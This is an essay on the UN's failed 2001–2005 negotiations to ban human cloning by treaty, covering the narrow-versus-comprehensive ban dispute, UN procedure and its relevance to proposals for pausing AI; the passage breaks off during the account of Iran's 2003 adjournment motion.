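# Why the United Nations failed to ban human cloning by treaty, and what that means for proposals to pause AI

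## Human cloning, and how the United Nations makes a treaty

Between 2001 and 2005, the member states of the United Nations tried to agree on a treaty against human reproductive cloning, which means making a cloned embryo and implanting it in a womb to produce a child. France and Germany proposed the treaty, and no government defended the practice, but the states never began negotiating a text because they disagreed about research cloning, in which scientists make a cloned embryo and destroy it to derive stem cells. In March 2005, the UN General Assembly instead adopted a nonbinding declaration on a divided vote. Campaigners who want governments to prohibit the most powerful forms of artificial intelligence now cite human cloning as a precedent.

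*Consideration at the United Nations of an International Prohibition on the Cloning* (2007), an article in a journal of international law, attributes the trouble to several causes. States disagreed about what human dignity means and how far it should limit research. They also had economic interests at stake, since the research might lead to cures for major diseases, and countries without the technology had a chance to restrain those that had it. These disagreements could all affect the treaty because the first half of the laboratory procedure is the same whether or not the goal is to produce a baby.

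### One technique, two uses

The usual way to clone a mammal is somatic cell nuclear transfer. A somatic cell is an ordinary body cell, such as a skin or udder cell, rather than a sperm or an egg. The National Research Council's *Scientific and Medical Aspects of Human Reproductive Cloning* (2002), a report from the US National Academies, describes the steps. A technician removes the chromosomes from an egg and replaces them with the nucleus of a somatic cell, which may come straight from the individual to be cloned, from a culture dish or from frozen tissue. The technician then stimulates the egg, which sometimes makes it divide. If it keeps dividing, it becomes a blastocyst, an embryo of roughly 64 to 200 cells that has not yet implanted in a womb.

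No sperm takes part, so the nuclear DNA comes from one genetic parent. But the egg also carries mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy and have a little DNA of their own. Unless the egg comes from the nucleus donor or the donor's mother, the clone's mitochondrial genes will differ somewhat from the donor's. The Council of Europe's 1998 protocol against cloning therefore treats two people as genetically identical if they share the same nuclear genes (Arsanjani 2006, *Negotiating the UN Declaration on Human Cloning*).

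The two uses diverge at the blastocyst stage. For reproductive cloning, a doctor transfers the embryo to a uterus, where it may implant and grow to birth. For research cloning, a scientist removes the blastocyst's inner cell mass, a clump of cells inside it, which ends the embryo's development. The scientist then grows these cells in culture as a line of embryonic stem cells, which can multiply for long periods and give rise to virtually every type of cell in the body. Campaigners and scientists describe the overlap between the two uses in the same terms. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Research Cloning Frequently Asked Questions* calls the procedure identical until the embryo is used for one purpose or the other.

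After that point, confusion is unlikely. The National Research Council thought it very unlikely that a clump of human embryonic stem cells, placed in a uterus, would implant and develop into a fetus. The clump lacks properly formed trophoblast, the outer layer of the blastocyst, which helps to form the placenta and supplies the signals that fix where the head and rump will be. A cloned blastocyst in a dish, by contrast, might still become a baby.

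Scientists wanted the stem cells chiefly because they would carry the patient's own nuclear DNA, so tissue grown from them should provoke less rejection after a transplant. They also hoped to study inherited disease in cells that are hard to obtain from living people, such as nerve cells from patients with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis. In 2002 these uses were mostly unproven, though mouse embryonic stem cells had given encouraging results for diabetes, Parkinson's disease and spinal cord injury. The foreign mitochondria might still cause some rejection, and cells cloned from a patient with a genetic disorder would carry the same defect. The council's panel wanted research on both adult and embryonic stem cells because nobody yet knew how useful either would be.

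Reproductive and research cloning begin with the same steps, which makes it hard to write a law against either one. A narrow ban, which prohibits only reproductive cloning, has to prevent a single act, the transfer of a cloned embryo into a womb. It leaves laboratories free to make cloned embryos, any of which somebody might later implant. A comprehensive ban prohibits all cloning of human embryos, so it applies earlier, from the work on the egg, and stops the medical research too. The difficulty is also moral. The Congressional Research Service's *Human Cloning*, a briefing for the US Congress, names the moral status of the embryo and the relief of suffering as the issues that research cloning raises. Someone who regards the embryo as a person may well find the narrow ban worse than incomplete, since it allows embryos to be created on the understanding that they will be destroyed. People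 who don't share that view will see the comprehensive ban as an obstacle to treating the sick that protects no one.

### Dolly and the prospect of a cloned child

As an animal grows, its cells specialise, and biologists had long wondered whether this permanently changes their genetic material. In earlier experiments on amphibians, nuclei from adult skin cells had supported development only to the tadpole stage. The birth of Dolly the sheep showed that genetic material from an adult mammal's cell could still produce a whole animal. According to the University of Edinburgh's *The Life of Dolly*, a team at the Roslin Institute in Scotland combined a mammary cell from a six-year-old Finn Dorset ewe with an egg from a Scottish Blackface, and a Blackface surrogate gave birth to Dolly on 5 July 1996. Dolly's white face was an early sign of success, because a lamb related to the surrogate would have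 had a black one.

Dolly was the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. The first cloned mammal was another sheep, cloned from an embryo's cell in 1984. *Viable offspring derived from fetal and adult mammalian cells* (Wilmut, Schnieke and colleagues, 1997) concluded that the adult cell's specialisation had not irreversibly altered the genetic material that an animal needs to develop to term. However, the mammary culture might have contained a few relatively unspecialised stem cells, and the researchers could not exclude the possibility that Dolly came from one of those.

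The team starved the donor cells for five days by cutting the serum in their culture medium from 10 per cent to 0.5 per cent. This stopped the cells growing and, the researchers believed, made their DNA easier for the egg to reprogram. Electrical pulses then fused each cell with an emptied egg and started development. Wilmut and colleagues fused 277 eggs with mammary cells, and 29 of these grew into embryos fit to transfer. They placed the embryos in 13 ewes, which led to one pregnancy and one live lamb. Across the whole experiment, which also used cells from a fetus and an embryo, 62 per cent of the fetuses seen on early scans did not survive, compared with an estimated 6 per cent after natural mating.

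Those figures mostly failed to calm people, though they should have. The Roslin Institute announced Dolly on 22 February 1997 and received 3,000 telephone calls in the following week. Members of Congress and legislators in about a dozen American states introduced bills against human cloning almost at once, according to the National Bioethics Advisory Commission's *Legal and Policy Considerations*, part of a review for the US government. The dispute over what a ban should cover began in those first weeks. Some of the bills would have extended well beyond babies, "either deliberately or inadvertently", to research on human cell lines and DNA sequences.

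The commission also identified a gap in the law. The US government had placed a moratorium on federal funding for cloning human beings, but no American statute directly addressed an attempt to create a child this way, and existing rules would not have stopped every privately funded effort. Fertility clinics already knew how to collect human eggs and transfer embryos, so it was easy to imagine one of them trying.

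Severino Antinori, an Italian embryologist who helped a 63-year-old woman have a baby in 1994, later announced a plan to clone a human being, as Arsanjani notes. On 7 August 2001 several researchers told the US National Academy of Sciences that they had similar plans, according to McMahon's report for Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, *UN: Global Cloning Ban Will Take Time* (2001). But in 2002 the National Research Council reported that nobody had managed to clone a monkey from an adult cell, and that success rates in other animals were generally low. A clinic that tried to clone a human might therefore have caused many miscarriages, and perhaps produced a child with severe abnormalities, long before it produced a healthy one.

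The bioethics commission based its case on that danger. It judged that an attempt would expose the child to unacceptable risks, and that this alone justified a prohibition for the time being. Its members could not agree on how to weigh the other objections, about identity, family and the meaning of being human, and said that these might or might not be enough to justify one in future. So the agreement that nobody should clone a baby covered at least two different positions. The safety objection could lapse if the technique improved, but the objection from human dignity, on which the first worldwide text was based, could not.

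### Article 11 of the UNESCO declaration

UNESCO, the UN's organisation for education, science and culture, adopted its Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights on 11 November 1997, less than nine months after the news about Dolly. Article 11, which Arsanjani reproduces, rules out practices that are "contrary to human dignity, such as reproductive cloning of human beings". It also invites states and competent international organisations to cooperate in identifying such practices and in taking the national or international measures needed to uphold the declaration's principles.

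The words "such as" allow two readings, and both were used in the later dispute. A supporter of the narrow ban could say that the article condemns reproductive cloning but does not mention research cloning, so each state may judge that for itself. A supporter of the comprehensive ban could answer that "such as" introduces an example, so reproductive cloning belongs to a wider class of offences against dignity that may also include research cloning. The second sentence supports this reading, because states would hardly need to identify further practices if the list were already complete. But the article names no other practices and gives no test of human dignity that would settle whether research cloning belongs on the list. The UN General Assembly's *United Nations Declaration on Human Cloning* (2005) kept the ambiguity by repeating the phrase, including "such as", in its preamble.

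The Assembly endorsed UNESCO's text in December 1998, but the Progress Educational Trust's *France and Germany urge international cloning ban* pointed out that the text had no legal force and that France and Germany wanted a binding treaty.

### How a treaty starts at the United Nations

A UN treaty of this kind begins when one or more governments ask for an item on the agenda of the General Assembly, where every member state has a seat and a vote. If the Assembly takes up the item, it can refer the work to an ad hoc committee, a temporary body with a single task, as it did for cloning on 12 December 2001. The UN's record of the talks, *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning of Human Beings*, shows that the committee was open to all member states, and to non-member states that belonged to a UN specialised agency or the International Atomic Energy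 Agency.

The committee's first job was to prepare a negotiating mandate, which is a decision by the Assembly on what the treaty will cover, with a list of the legal issues to address and the existing agreements to take into account. The Assembly had to adopt a mandate before it could reconvene the committee to negotiate the treaty itself. This order saves diplomats from drafting forty articles on a subject they have not agreed to regulate. But it also means that the hardest question, how much to ban, comes up before there is any text to bargain over, and that a state that wants a wider treaty can hold up a narrower one without speaking in favour of the practice both would prohibit. These drawbacks proved serious for cloning, and the Assembly never adopted a mandate on it.

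Between sessions of an ad hoc committee, the work can pass to the Sixth Committee, the General Assembly's legal committee, where every member state also has a seat. The Sixth Committee can set up a working group to go through the proposals. Delegations then submit draft resolutions, and the committee sends its recommendation to the full Assembly, which makes the final decision.

States can adopt a resolution by majority vote, but many prefer to adopt legal instruments by consensus, meaning without a vote because no delegation objects strongly enough to call for one. They prefer this because a treaty binds only the states that join it, and if a majority outvotes the countries with the relevant laboratories, those countries may ignore the treaty. Consensus is possible even on touchy subjects. In April 2005, five weeks after the divided vote on cloning, the Assembly adopted a convention against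 nuclear terrorism by consensus. However, waiting for everyone to agree gives a determined minority a good deal of power over the timetable.

Under rule 116 of the Assembly's rules of procedure, a delegation that wants to avoid choosing between proposals can also move to adjourn the debate on an item. If the motion carries, discussion stops and the committee does not vote on the proposals before it. A government can support the motion because it dislikes both rival drafts, expects the one it prefers to lose, or has not made up its mind. In November 2003, Iran moved to adjourn the cloning debate on behalf of the Organization of the Islamic Conference, the bloc of Muslim-majority states, and the vote on its motion decided that year's round of talks.

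The process may end in a convention or a declaration. A convention is a treaty that governments sign and then ratify, often after a vote in their parliaments. Once enough governments have ratified it, it binds those that have done so. The Progress Educational Trust called this difficult "even on the most uncontroversial subjects", and McMahon expected a cloning convention to take years. A declaration needs no ratification and is complete on the day the Assembly adopts it. It states a position that governments may cite at home or in later negotiations, but it creates no legal duties for states.

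### Terms from the AI debate

Unlike a permanent ban, a moratorium lasts for a set time or until stated conditions are met. The Congressional Research Service reports that in July 2002 a council advising the US president unanimously recommended a ban on reproductive cloning but, by 10 votes to 7, only a four-year moratorium on research cloning. A moratorium on AI development would halt the making of new systems above some level of capability, while people kept using existing ones. It would mainly target training, in which a developer runs a model through enormous quantities of data and adjusts its internal settings until it performs well. Some campaigners specifically want to stop superintelligence, meaning an AI system that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Training such a system would presumably take a great deal of compute, the computing power used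 to train or run AI, which engineers count in operations or in chips. Some proposals set their legal limits in compute because inspectors can find chips, whereas a system's abilities are hard to predict before it is trained.

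## The French and German proposal for a narrow ban, 2001 to 2002

France and Germany asked the General Assembly to put human cloning on its agenda in August 2001, the same month that several researchers announced plans to clone a human being. The request covered only reproductive cloning, according to UN News' *General Assembly committee to discuss proposed ban on human cloning* (2001).

The two governments left research cloning out of their proposal, although both already regulated it strictly at home. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *2003 CGS Report on the UN Cloning Treaty Negotiations* (2003), they reasoned that a wider treaty could not win the consensus that a UN convention needs in practice, while a ban on reproductive cloning would be valuable in itself and would set a precedent. Christian Much, who spoke for Germany throughout the talks, argued that only a narrow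 proposal could bring results in time to "win the race against some irresponsible researchers".

They also had to choose where to negotiate. The Council of Europe's protocol against cloning bound only the countries that had joined it. According to the United Nations' *Summary record of the 16th meeting* (2002), Much warned that researchers might seek safe havens in countries without rules. A treaty made in the General Assembly, where every member state sits, had at least a chance of closing these gaps. The Sixth Committee also had experience with treaties that require states to criminalize an act and settle which states may prosecute it. On the morning it approved the cloning proposal, it also discussed two draft conventions against terrorism. The sponsors had a similar treaty in mind for cloning, and later listed penalties and jurisdiction among its likely contents.

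### Fifty sponsors for a committee

France introduced the draft resolution in the Sixth Committee on 19 November 2001 and called it purely procedural. An ad hoc committee would work out a mandate in 2002 so that negotiations on the treaty could begin in 2003. According to the United Nations press release on the debate, the French delegate said that the plan had no bearing on other types of cloning, and Much said that the sponsors would continue to insist on this limit.

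The catalogue entry for the draft, the United Nations' *International convention against the reproductive cloning of human beings* (2001), lists 48 sponsors besides France and Germany. Of these, 11 spoke that morning. Lithuania thought cloning cells was acceptable and Russia wanted provisions on laboratories, but the other nine discussed nothing beyond reproductive cloning. Most of the sponsors had therefore backed a committee without stating any view on what it should eventually ban.

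Two delegations did raise the matter. Renato Martino, the observer for the Holy See, said that states must also deal with embryos created to be destroyed, which he considered an even more serious offence against human dignity. Grenada's delegate, a public health academic at Columbia University, worried instead that a prohibition might drive research underground, and wanted a convention "on rather than against" reproductive cloning. He withdrew the idea, and a year later Grenada was sponsoring the comprehensive ban. The committee approved the draft and the General Assembly adopted it as resolution 56/93 on 12 December 2001, both without a vote.

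This agreement lasted less than three months. The ad hoc committee met from 25 February to 1 March 2002 and heard five experts on genetics and bioethics on its first day. By then Much was calling the choice between a total ban and an exception for research "the real fundamental issue", as Wurst (2002) reported in *Cloning*. Spain, Ireland and Italy, which had all sponsored the resolution, asked for a comprehensive ban, according to *Franco-German Partial-Cloning Ban Faces Broad Opposition at UN* by C-Fam, a campaign group that also wanted one. The committee ended its session without a mandate. The United Nations' *Committee Charged with Elaborating Convention to Ban Human Cloning Concludes First Session* reports that the chairman, Peter Tomka of Slovakia, said the committee had gone as far as it could.

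Arsanjani names ten original sponsors that later opposed the resolution's approach: Andorra, Haiti, Honduras, Italy, Nigeria, Portugal, San Marino, Sierra Leone, Spain and Uganda. Costa Rica probably belongs on the list too, since it sponsored the 2001 draft and then became one of the most active opponents of a narrow treaty. Several of these governments may not have changed their minds, because they may have had no position on research cloning until somebody asked them for one.

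### Spain's case against a partial ban

Spain set out its reasons in a memorandum to a Sixth Committee working group that met from 23 to 27 September 2002. The group's report, the United Nations' *International convention against the reproductive cloning of human beings* (2002), reproduces the memorandum and the sponsors' reply.

Spain first argued that research cloning is already an experiment on human embryos. It cited the Oviedo Convention, a European treaty on biomedicine that forbids the creation of embryos for research. The convention explained Spain's own obligations but bound only the states that had ratified it. Spain then argued that bans on both kinds of cloning protect human dignity, so a law against just one kind would have no legal basis. This follows only if an embryo in a dish has the dignity of a person, which was the point in dispute.

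The other arguments against a partial ban depended less on the embryo's status, so they were better suited to a committee of lawyers. Spain argued that a partial ban would imply permission for whatever it left out, so governments might read it as tacit acceptance of research cloning, and campaigners would use it to demand express authorisation. In October, Costa Rica's delegate, Carlos Díaz Paniagua, made the point more strictly, arguing that private individuals may do anything the law does not expressly prohibit. The sponsors had tried to prevent this reading with a clause stating that the ban did not imply the "authorization" of other forms of cloning. At China's suggestion, they changed the word to "endorsement".

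Díaz Paniagua was right that a disclaimer prohibits nothing. However, no worldwide treaty prohibited research cloning before the talks either, so a narrow ban would have left its legal status roughly unchanged. The political effect is harder to dismiss, because a government could more easily have presented research cloning as the respectable use of the technique once the UN had outlawed the cloning of babies.

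Spain's other main premise was that a state should be able to monitor a prohibition and punish those who break it. That would be hard to do under a narrow ban, because cloning for research and cloning for reproduction use the same process until the embryo is implanted. An inspector who found a cloned embryo in a research laboratory would have found nothing illegal, and could not have known whether somebody meant to implant it. The American delegate, Sichan Siv, agreed, saying that once cloned embryos were available, it would be virtually impossible to control what people did with them.

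This is the best argument against the narrow ban, and it is partly correct. Lawful research would have produced more embryos and, perhaps more importantly, more people who knew how to make them. But this shows only that a narrow ban would be hard to enforce, and so would a comprehensive one. Inspectors enforcing a comprehensive ban would have to find secret work on eggs in a dish, whereas reproductive cloning also requires a doctor, a willing woman and a pregnancy, and produces a child whose DNA could serve as evidence.

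France and Germany answered, rather weakly, that the treaty would be effective because states would have to prohibit reproductive cloning and could add preventive measures of their own. Jonathan Huston of Liechtenstein argued more convincingly that many countries would find a comprehensive treaty too sweeping to join and could then become the havens that everyone feared. He said that an effective treaty had to bind at least the countries where cloning experiments were likely. If Huston was right about who would stay out, the comprehensive ban would have been less effective in those countries, even though it prohibited more.

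Spain also predicted that a partial ban would lead to clandestine reproductive cloning and an illegal trade in human eggs. It warned that cells from cloned embryos might cause tumours or carry unknown genetic defects, and argued that adult stem cells offered a safer route to the same treatments. These medical concerns were reasons for caution about therapies, but they hardly required a treaty against laboratory research. Spain added that a total prohibition would help to concentrate resources on safer research "even for a reasonable period of time". So at least one leading opponent of research cloning could see some value in a temporary ban.

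### The race, and the offer of a second treaty

France and Germany argued that a ban on reproductive cloning was urgent. In their paper for the working group, they wrote that some scientists had already announced attempts to implant cloned embryos, and that the risk that one would succeed grew daily. All states condemned reproductive cloning, but they disagreed about research cloning. The sponsors argued that if states insisted on settling both together, they would lose the chance to ban reproductive cloning.

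On 17 October 2002, Much argued that an all-or-nothing approach helped people who claimed to be close to producing a cloned baby. He named Severino Antinori, an Italian doctor, and Panayiotis Zavos, who was based in the United States, and said they had announced a possible birth within a year or two. He also mentioned the Raelians, a sect that claimed to have pregnancies under way. He wanted a treaty partly to discourage their backers, most of them private. According to the United Nations press account of the meeting, he proposed telling these investors that they could expect "a solid reputation as an enemy of humanity" instead of a Nobel Prize.

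The sponsors hoped to have a draft treaty by the end of 2003, and governments would then have had to sign and ratify it, so a convention could not have stopped a birth expected in 2003 or 2004. National laws might have prevented one, and the sponsors did ask states to pass them during the negotiations. The threat of an imminent birth was therefore a better reason for national bans than for a quick treaty, though a UN mandate might have embarrassed some governments into acting.

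To win over supporters of a comprehensive ban, France and Germany offered to proceed "step by step". States would first conclude a treaty against reproductive cloning, then address other forms of cloning, possibly in a second treaty. The sponsors' first paper left the second step to "interested States". Under their revised text of September, the General Assembly would "favourably consider" any proposal for further negotiations as soon as it had finished the first treaty, and the World Health Organization and UNESCO would start preparing for those negotiations immediately. The United Kingdom asked for weaker language, under which the Assembly would carefully consider the most appropriate international approach. By October the sponsors promised only to consider, "as a priority", proposals on issues related to other forms of cloning.

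Díaz Paniagua objected that under this plan the second round might produce only regulation, and no ban of any kind. His side would also have had less to bargain with by then. Everyone wanted a treaty against cloning babies, so the opponents of research cloning could demand something in return for it until it was finished. After that, they would have had nothing to offer the governments that were reluctant to ban research cloning.

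Governments that wanted to permit the research thought the offer went too far. Arsanjani notes that the United Kingdom had originally wanted to leave the regulation of stem cell research entirely to domestic law, so even talks about a second treaty were a substantial compromise. The United Kingdom had sponsored the 2001 resolution but did not sponsor the October 2002 draft.

The offer persuaded Norway, which opposed both kinds of cloning and had a bill before its parliament to ban research cloning. Norway feared that the alternative was delay, and expected a second treaty to follow quickly. Gabon also accepted the plan, though it wanted the promise of further treaties to be more binding. Most opponents of research cloning had less trust that further treaties would follow.

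### Mexico's moratorium

Mexico proposed a moratorium on human cloning during the treaty negotiations. Until states adopted a convention against the cloning of human beings, they would not permit "any research, experiment, development or application" of techniques for that purpose on their territory. The General Assembly would have declared the moratorium in a resolution, which would not have bound states as a treaty does, but governments could have acted on it immediately.

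Both camps took up the idea but gave it different meanings. The supporters of a comprehensive ban copied Mexico's wording almost exactly into their own draft and applied it to all human cloning. France and Germany asked states to prohibit reproductive cloning at once, and to adopt a moratorium or a prohibition on other forms "that are contrary to human dignity". That phrase also came from Mexico, which had suggested it as an amendment to the French and German text. States disagreed about whether research cloning was contrary to human dignity, so each could decide that the request did not cover research cloning. Costa Rica complained about this.

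The comprehensive version had a different problem. It would have lasted until states adopted a convention, and they had no deadline for doing so. Opponents of research cloning would have had their ban from the first day, and little reason to hurry towards a treaty that might permit it. They could have delayed an agreement indefinitely while laboratories waited.

According to Tomka's summary, someone in the working group suggested banning reproductive cloning permanently and research cloning for at most five years. That would have removed the difficulty, because the temporary ban would have ended whether or not the diplomats agreed. The US president's advisory council had recommended a similar four-year pause in July, and Israel had passed a five-year ban on human cloning in 1998. Another suggestion was a single treaty with provisions on research cloning that each state could accept or reject.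 The drafts that reached the Sixth Committee included neither idea.

### Two drafts and no vote

On 17 October 2002 the committee received two rival draft resolutions. Germany introduced a mandate for a narrow ban, and Spain, with the Philippines and the United States, introduced one for a comprehensive ban. The committee's report, the United Nations' *International convention against the reproductive cloning of human beings* (2002), lists 22 sponsors for the narrow draft and 37 for the comprehensive draft in its final form. The press account gives the narrow draft 50 sponsors, but that is probably the figure for the 2001 resolution. Of the 50 governments that sponsored the 2001 resolution, 16 sponsored the narrow draft in 2002, five sponsored the comprehensive draft, and 29 sponsored neither.

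These lists are a poor guide to how a vote would have gone, since most states had not signed either draft. Of the delegations that spoke on 17 October, about ten wanted to deal with reproductive cloning first, and roughly half as many wanted to ban all human cloning at once. Sudan's statement mattered most because Sudan spoke for the Organization of the Islamic Conference. The bloc asked for essentially the same thing as France and Germany, a convention against reproductive cloning, with talks to begin in early 2003 and move on to broader questions afterwards.

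The bloc was divided. Nigeria, Kazakhstan and several other members sponsored the comprehensive draft, and Senegal wanted to ban any technique that destroyed embryos. Even so, the narrow ban probably had a slight advantage, and it never had a better chance. By the following autumn, the comprehensive draft had 45 sponsors and the narrow one had 14, according to the United Nations record of the talks. Neither France nor Germany was among the 14.

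But Sudan had also said that the Islamic states did not want a procedural battle, and had asked the two camps to agree on a single mandate. If France and Germany had called a vote, they might have annoyed the governments they needed to win it. The Sixth Committee was used to working by consensus, and it approved every other text that session without a vote. The United States was content to wait. An American official told Reuters that "no decision is better than a bad decision" (Mantell, 2002). Some observers suspected that Washington wanted a deadlock to please both religious conservatives and the American companies already doing the research. They were guessing at motives, but a deadlock would have suited both groups.

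On 6 November the committee's officers proposed that a working group return to the subject for five days, starting on 29 September 2003. The committee agreed the next day without a vote and took no action on either draft. Preston (2002), in *U.S., Pushing for Broader Ban, Blocks U.N. Anti-Cloning Move*, reported that the United States and 36 other countries had blocked the French and German initiative. That describes the result fairly, although France and Germany accepted the postponement. The United Nations press release on the meeting records Much's regret that the field was now open to anyone who wanted to clone a child. Mexico regretted the loss of the moratorium. San Marino and Ethiopia were relieved because they thought a vote would have made later agreement much harder.

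There were sound reasons to avoid a vote. A mandate passed over American objections might have led to a treaty without the United States. That would have been a serious gap, because Zavos and the Raelians were both based there and no federal statute prohibited what they were trying to do. France and Germany might also have lost the vote, which could have ended the project.

France and Germany should probably have taken the risk. A mandate was only permission to start negotiating, and the United States could have taken part and pressed for changes. Once there was a draft text, opponents would have had to explain why they were holding up a ban on something they wanted to ban. The sponsors had also told other governments that they were in a race against time, so it made little sense to accept a pause of almost eleven months in which the UN would do no work on the treaty. They did so to preserve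 the chance of consensus, but the two sides disagreed about whether states may allow scientists to create and destroy embryos, and another year was unlikely to change many minds.

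## The Costa Rican draft treaty and the vote of 80 to 79

Costa Rica used the pause to write a treaty. On 2 April 2003 its ambassador to the United Nations, Bruno Stagno Ugarte, sent Secretary-General Kofi Annan a draft convention to ban all human cloning, according to the Center for Public Integrity, an American investigative news organisation that interviewed dozens of diplomats in 2004. The draft was premature, because states were supposed to agree on a mandate before anyone wrote articles. But it let supporters of a comprehensive ban show other governments how they meant to enforce one.

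### Prosecutors instead of inspectors

Article 2 of the draft would have made it a crime to intentionally create a living organism, at any stage of physical development, that was genetically virtually identical to a human organism, living or dead. It gave two methods as examples, somatic cell nuclear transfer and embryo splitting (dividing an early embryo to make artificial twins). Because of the word "virtually", a defendant could not have argued that the egg's mitochondrial genes kept the embryo from being a clone. The reference to any stage of development mattered more, because it made the crime complete as soon as the embryo existed. A prosecutor would not have had to show that anyone planned to implant it.

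Costa Rica took its method of enforcement from the 1999 International Convention for the Suppression of the Financing of Terrorism. A state that joins that treaty must make financing terrorism a crime under its own law, with penalties that reflect the gravity of the offence. It must claim jurisdiction over offences committed on its territory and over those its citizens commit abroad. If a suspect is on its territory, it must extradite the suspect or pass the case to its own prosecutors, wherever the crime took place. The parties must also help one another gather evidence and exchange information that might prevent offences.

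The draft offered a partial answer to the problem of safe havens. Suppose that an Italian doctor had cloned an embryo in a country outside the treaty, and that Italy and Spain had both joined. Italy would have had jurisdiction over the doctor as its citizen. If the doctor later flew to Spain, the Spanish authorities would have had to send the doctor to Italy or take up the case themselves. The country where the doctor worked could have sheltered only someone who stayed there, a serious inconvenience for anyone who hoped to attend conferences and recruit patients abroad.

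The Chemical Weapons Convention requires governments to declare their chemical plants and admit international inspectors, who check whether the country is keeping its promises. The Costa Rican draft gave no international body the right to enter a laboratory. Each government would have policed its own scientists, and the others would have had to trust it to do so. France and Germany had gone slightly further in 2002 by including mechanisms to monitor implementation in their list of subjects for negotiation, according to the Spanish text of a United Nations report, but they never explained what these mechanisms would be.

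The Costa Rican draft did little to help police find cloned embryos, which is odd because the supporters of a comprehensive ban complained most about verification. On 20 October 2003 they brought a scientist, Professor Prentice, to address the Sixth Committee. According to the United Nations' *Summary record of the 10th meeting* (2005), Prentice repeated the argument from 2002 that nobody could verify compliance with a narrow ban. The draft would have made every cloned embryo illegal, which would have simplified matters for police only after they had found one.

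Prosecution works best against people whom governments want to catch. These included terrorist financiers, as well as Antinori, Zavos and the Raelians, whose plans no state defended. Prosecution works badly against research that a government licenses or funds. The United Kingdom licensed embryo research case by case, and South Korea funded research cloning. Police in those countries would have had no reason to arrest the scientists unless their governments had first joined the treaty and changed the law. Costa Rica's method of enforcement therefore suited a narrow ban better than the comprehensive one in its own draft.

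### Belgium's counter-proposal

The draft convention needed a mandate to proceed, so Costa Rica also sponsored a draft resolution that would have reconvened the ad hoc committee in 2004 to prepare a treaty against all human cloning. UN News' *General Assembly asked to consider draft resolution on human cloning* lists exceptions for cloning DNA, organs, plants, tissues, non-human animals and cells other than human embryos. States would have banned human cloning at home while they negotiated. The resolution also called for redirecting money that might have gone to human cloning toward pressing global issues, which must have appealed to poorer governments.

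Belgium introduced the rival text on the same afternoon as Costa Rica, building on ideas from France and Germany. It replaced the plan for two successive treaties with a single convention, to be drafted by the end of 2004 if possible. The convention would ban reproductive cloning absolutely. Each party would also have to control other forms of human cloning, but could choose whether to do this with a ban, a moratorium or legislation.

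In substance this was still a narrow ban, since each state would decide for itself whether to allow research cloning. Belgium's delegate said that no state would have to renounce its convictions. But the added duty would have required any country without a law on research cloning to pass one, and in 2003 most countries had none. The United Kingdom would have had to change almost nothing, because its licensing system already met the duty.

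The United Nations' *Summary record of the 11th meeting* (2003) reports that the Philippines called this approach a "conceptual trap" because laboratories could go on making cloned embryos and using them for research. Chile objected that the text left the matter to individual states and so missed the chance to set an international standard. Belgium had no good reply to this, because it had offered its opponents the freedom to forbid research cloning at home, which they already had, but they wanted to stop it in other countries.

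### Countries with and without the technology

Stagno named 56 sponsors on 20 October. They included the United States, Italy, Spain, Portugal and the Philippines, but most were small or poor countries, among them Nauru, Tuvalu, Lesotho and Haiti. The Holy See, a non-voting observer, supported them. Eighteen of the sponsors were African, and the Center for Public Integrity reported that no African country except South Africa was known to do any research in the field. South Africa sponsored the Belgian text, as did the United Kingdom, China, Japan, Sweden and nine others.

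Most of the governments behind the comprehensive ban were offering to give up research that nobody in their countries was doing. The United States was the large exception, with the biggest biotechnology industry in the world, and Italy and Spain also had capable scientists. Few of the ban's supporters had passed laws on cloning. A European diplomat on the other side told the Center for Public Integrity that the countries supporting Belgium did have such laws, and called the contrast "a fairly big disconnect". Costa Rica had no law mentioning cloning, according to The Tico Times' *Global ban on cloning fails C.R. raises cloning concerns* (2004).

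These governments did have something at stake, because research cloning used large numbers of human eggs that women had to provide. Tanzania's delegate, Mwandembwa, expected that most developing countries could not afford the equipment and would take part only by having their women supply eggs to richer countries "under exploitative conditions". Stagno similarly feared that researchers would go to developing countries and give hormone treatments to poorly informed women in inadequate hospitals. These worries were reasonable, though the trade did not yet exist on any scale. But the comprehensive ban would have done little about them if the countries with the laboratories stayed out, because their scientists could have gone on buying eggs without breaking their own law.

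On 21 October the British delegate, Woodeson, told the committee that her government could "never be a party" to a global ban on research cloning. She said that members of Parliament had voted by three to one in 2001 to allow the research, and that it would be indefensible to deny patients the chance of new treatments. In December another British envoy, Adam Thomson, said that the United Kingdom would not help to draft such a convention or apply it in national law, according to the Center for Public Integrity. British officials denied that money had influenced them. The denial is hard to accept completely, because the country had nearly 400 biotechnology companies, but the government could have had a commercial interest in the policy and also believed in it.

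Sweden's delegate, Miller, warned more generally that negotiations without consensus would "exclude the very States which had a scientific knowledge of cloning techniques". UN diplomats interviewed in 2004 expected Japan, China, South Korea, Singapore, India, South Africa and many Western countries to refuse to ratify a comprehensive ban. If they were right, the treaty would have applied mainly to countries with little or no cloning research to prohibit.

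The American delegate, Willson, thought this gave too much power to the states that refused. According to the United Nations record, she argued that a few states that would not ratify a treaty should not "paralyse the many which would support one". She accused some of them of protecting their commercial interests. She also pointed out that the committee had adopted 43 draft resolutions by vote during her years as a member, so its tradition of consensus was looser than people claimed.

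Willson was right about procedure, and Belgium had overstated its case the day before by saying that a convention adopted by vote would lack legitimacy. Governments had adopted the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court by vote in 1998, against the wishes of the United States, and delegates had spent most of the afternoon of 20 October congratulating the new court. But the court can try a foreigner who commits a crime on a member's territory, so its treaty has some effect on countries that reject it. A cloning treaty would have had much less effect on a British scientist working in a British laboratory, who at most might have had to be careful about foreign travel.

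### Iran's motion

The ambassadors of the Organization of the Islamic Conference agreed on 28 October to ask for a two-year delay. Most members of the bloc had no policy on research cloning yet, and an Iranian legal adviser said that prominent theologians had not ruled on it. Iran announced the motion on 31 October and put it to the committee on 6 November. According to the United Nations press release on the meeting, Iran explained that the bloc supported neither draft and hoped further study would produce a better basis for consensus.

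The rules allowed two speakers on each side. Belgium spoke for the motion, although the motion would prevent a vote on Belgium's own text. Its delegate admitted that the delay was not a satisfactory solution, but preferred it to a divisive vote and expected scientific developments to inform the debate in the meantime. India agreed. Uganda, a member of the Islamic bloc and a sponsor of the Costa Rican text, opposed the motion because the matter had been urgent in 2001 and was no less important now. Spain argued that Iran was presenting a decision as a procedural motion, since rule 116 allows a committee to adjourn a debate but not to postpone an item for two years.

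Spain had a point, because the motion would do more than end the morning's debate. It would also set the next discussion for two years later. The chairman, Lauro Baja, put it to the vote anyway, although his own country, the Philippines, sponsored the text that the motion would shelve.

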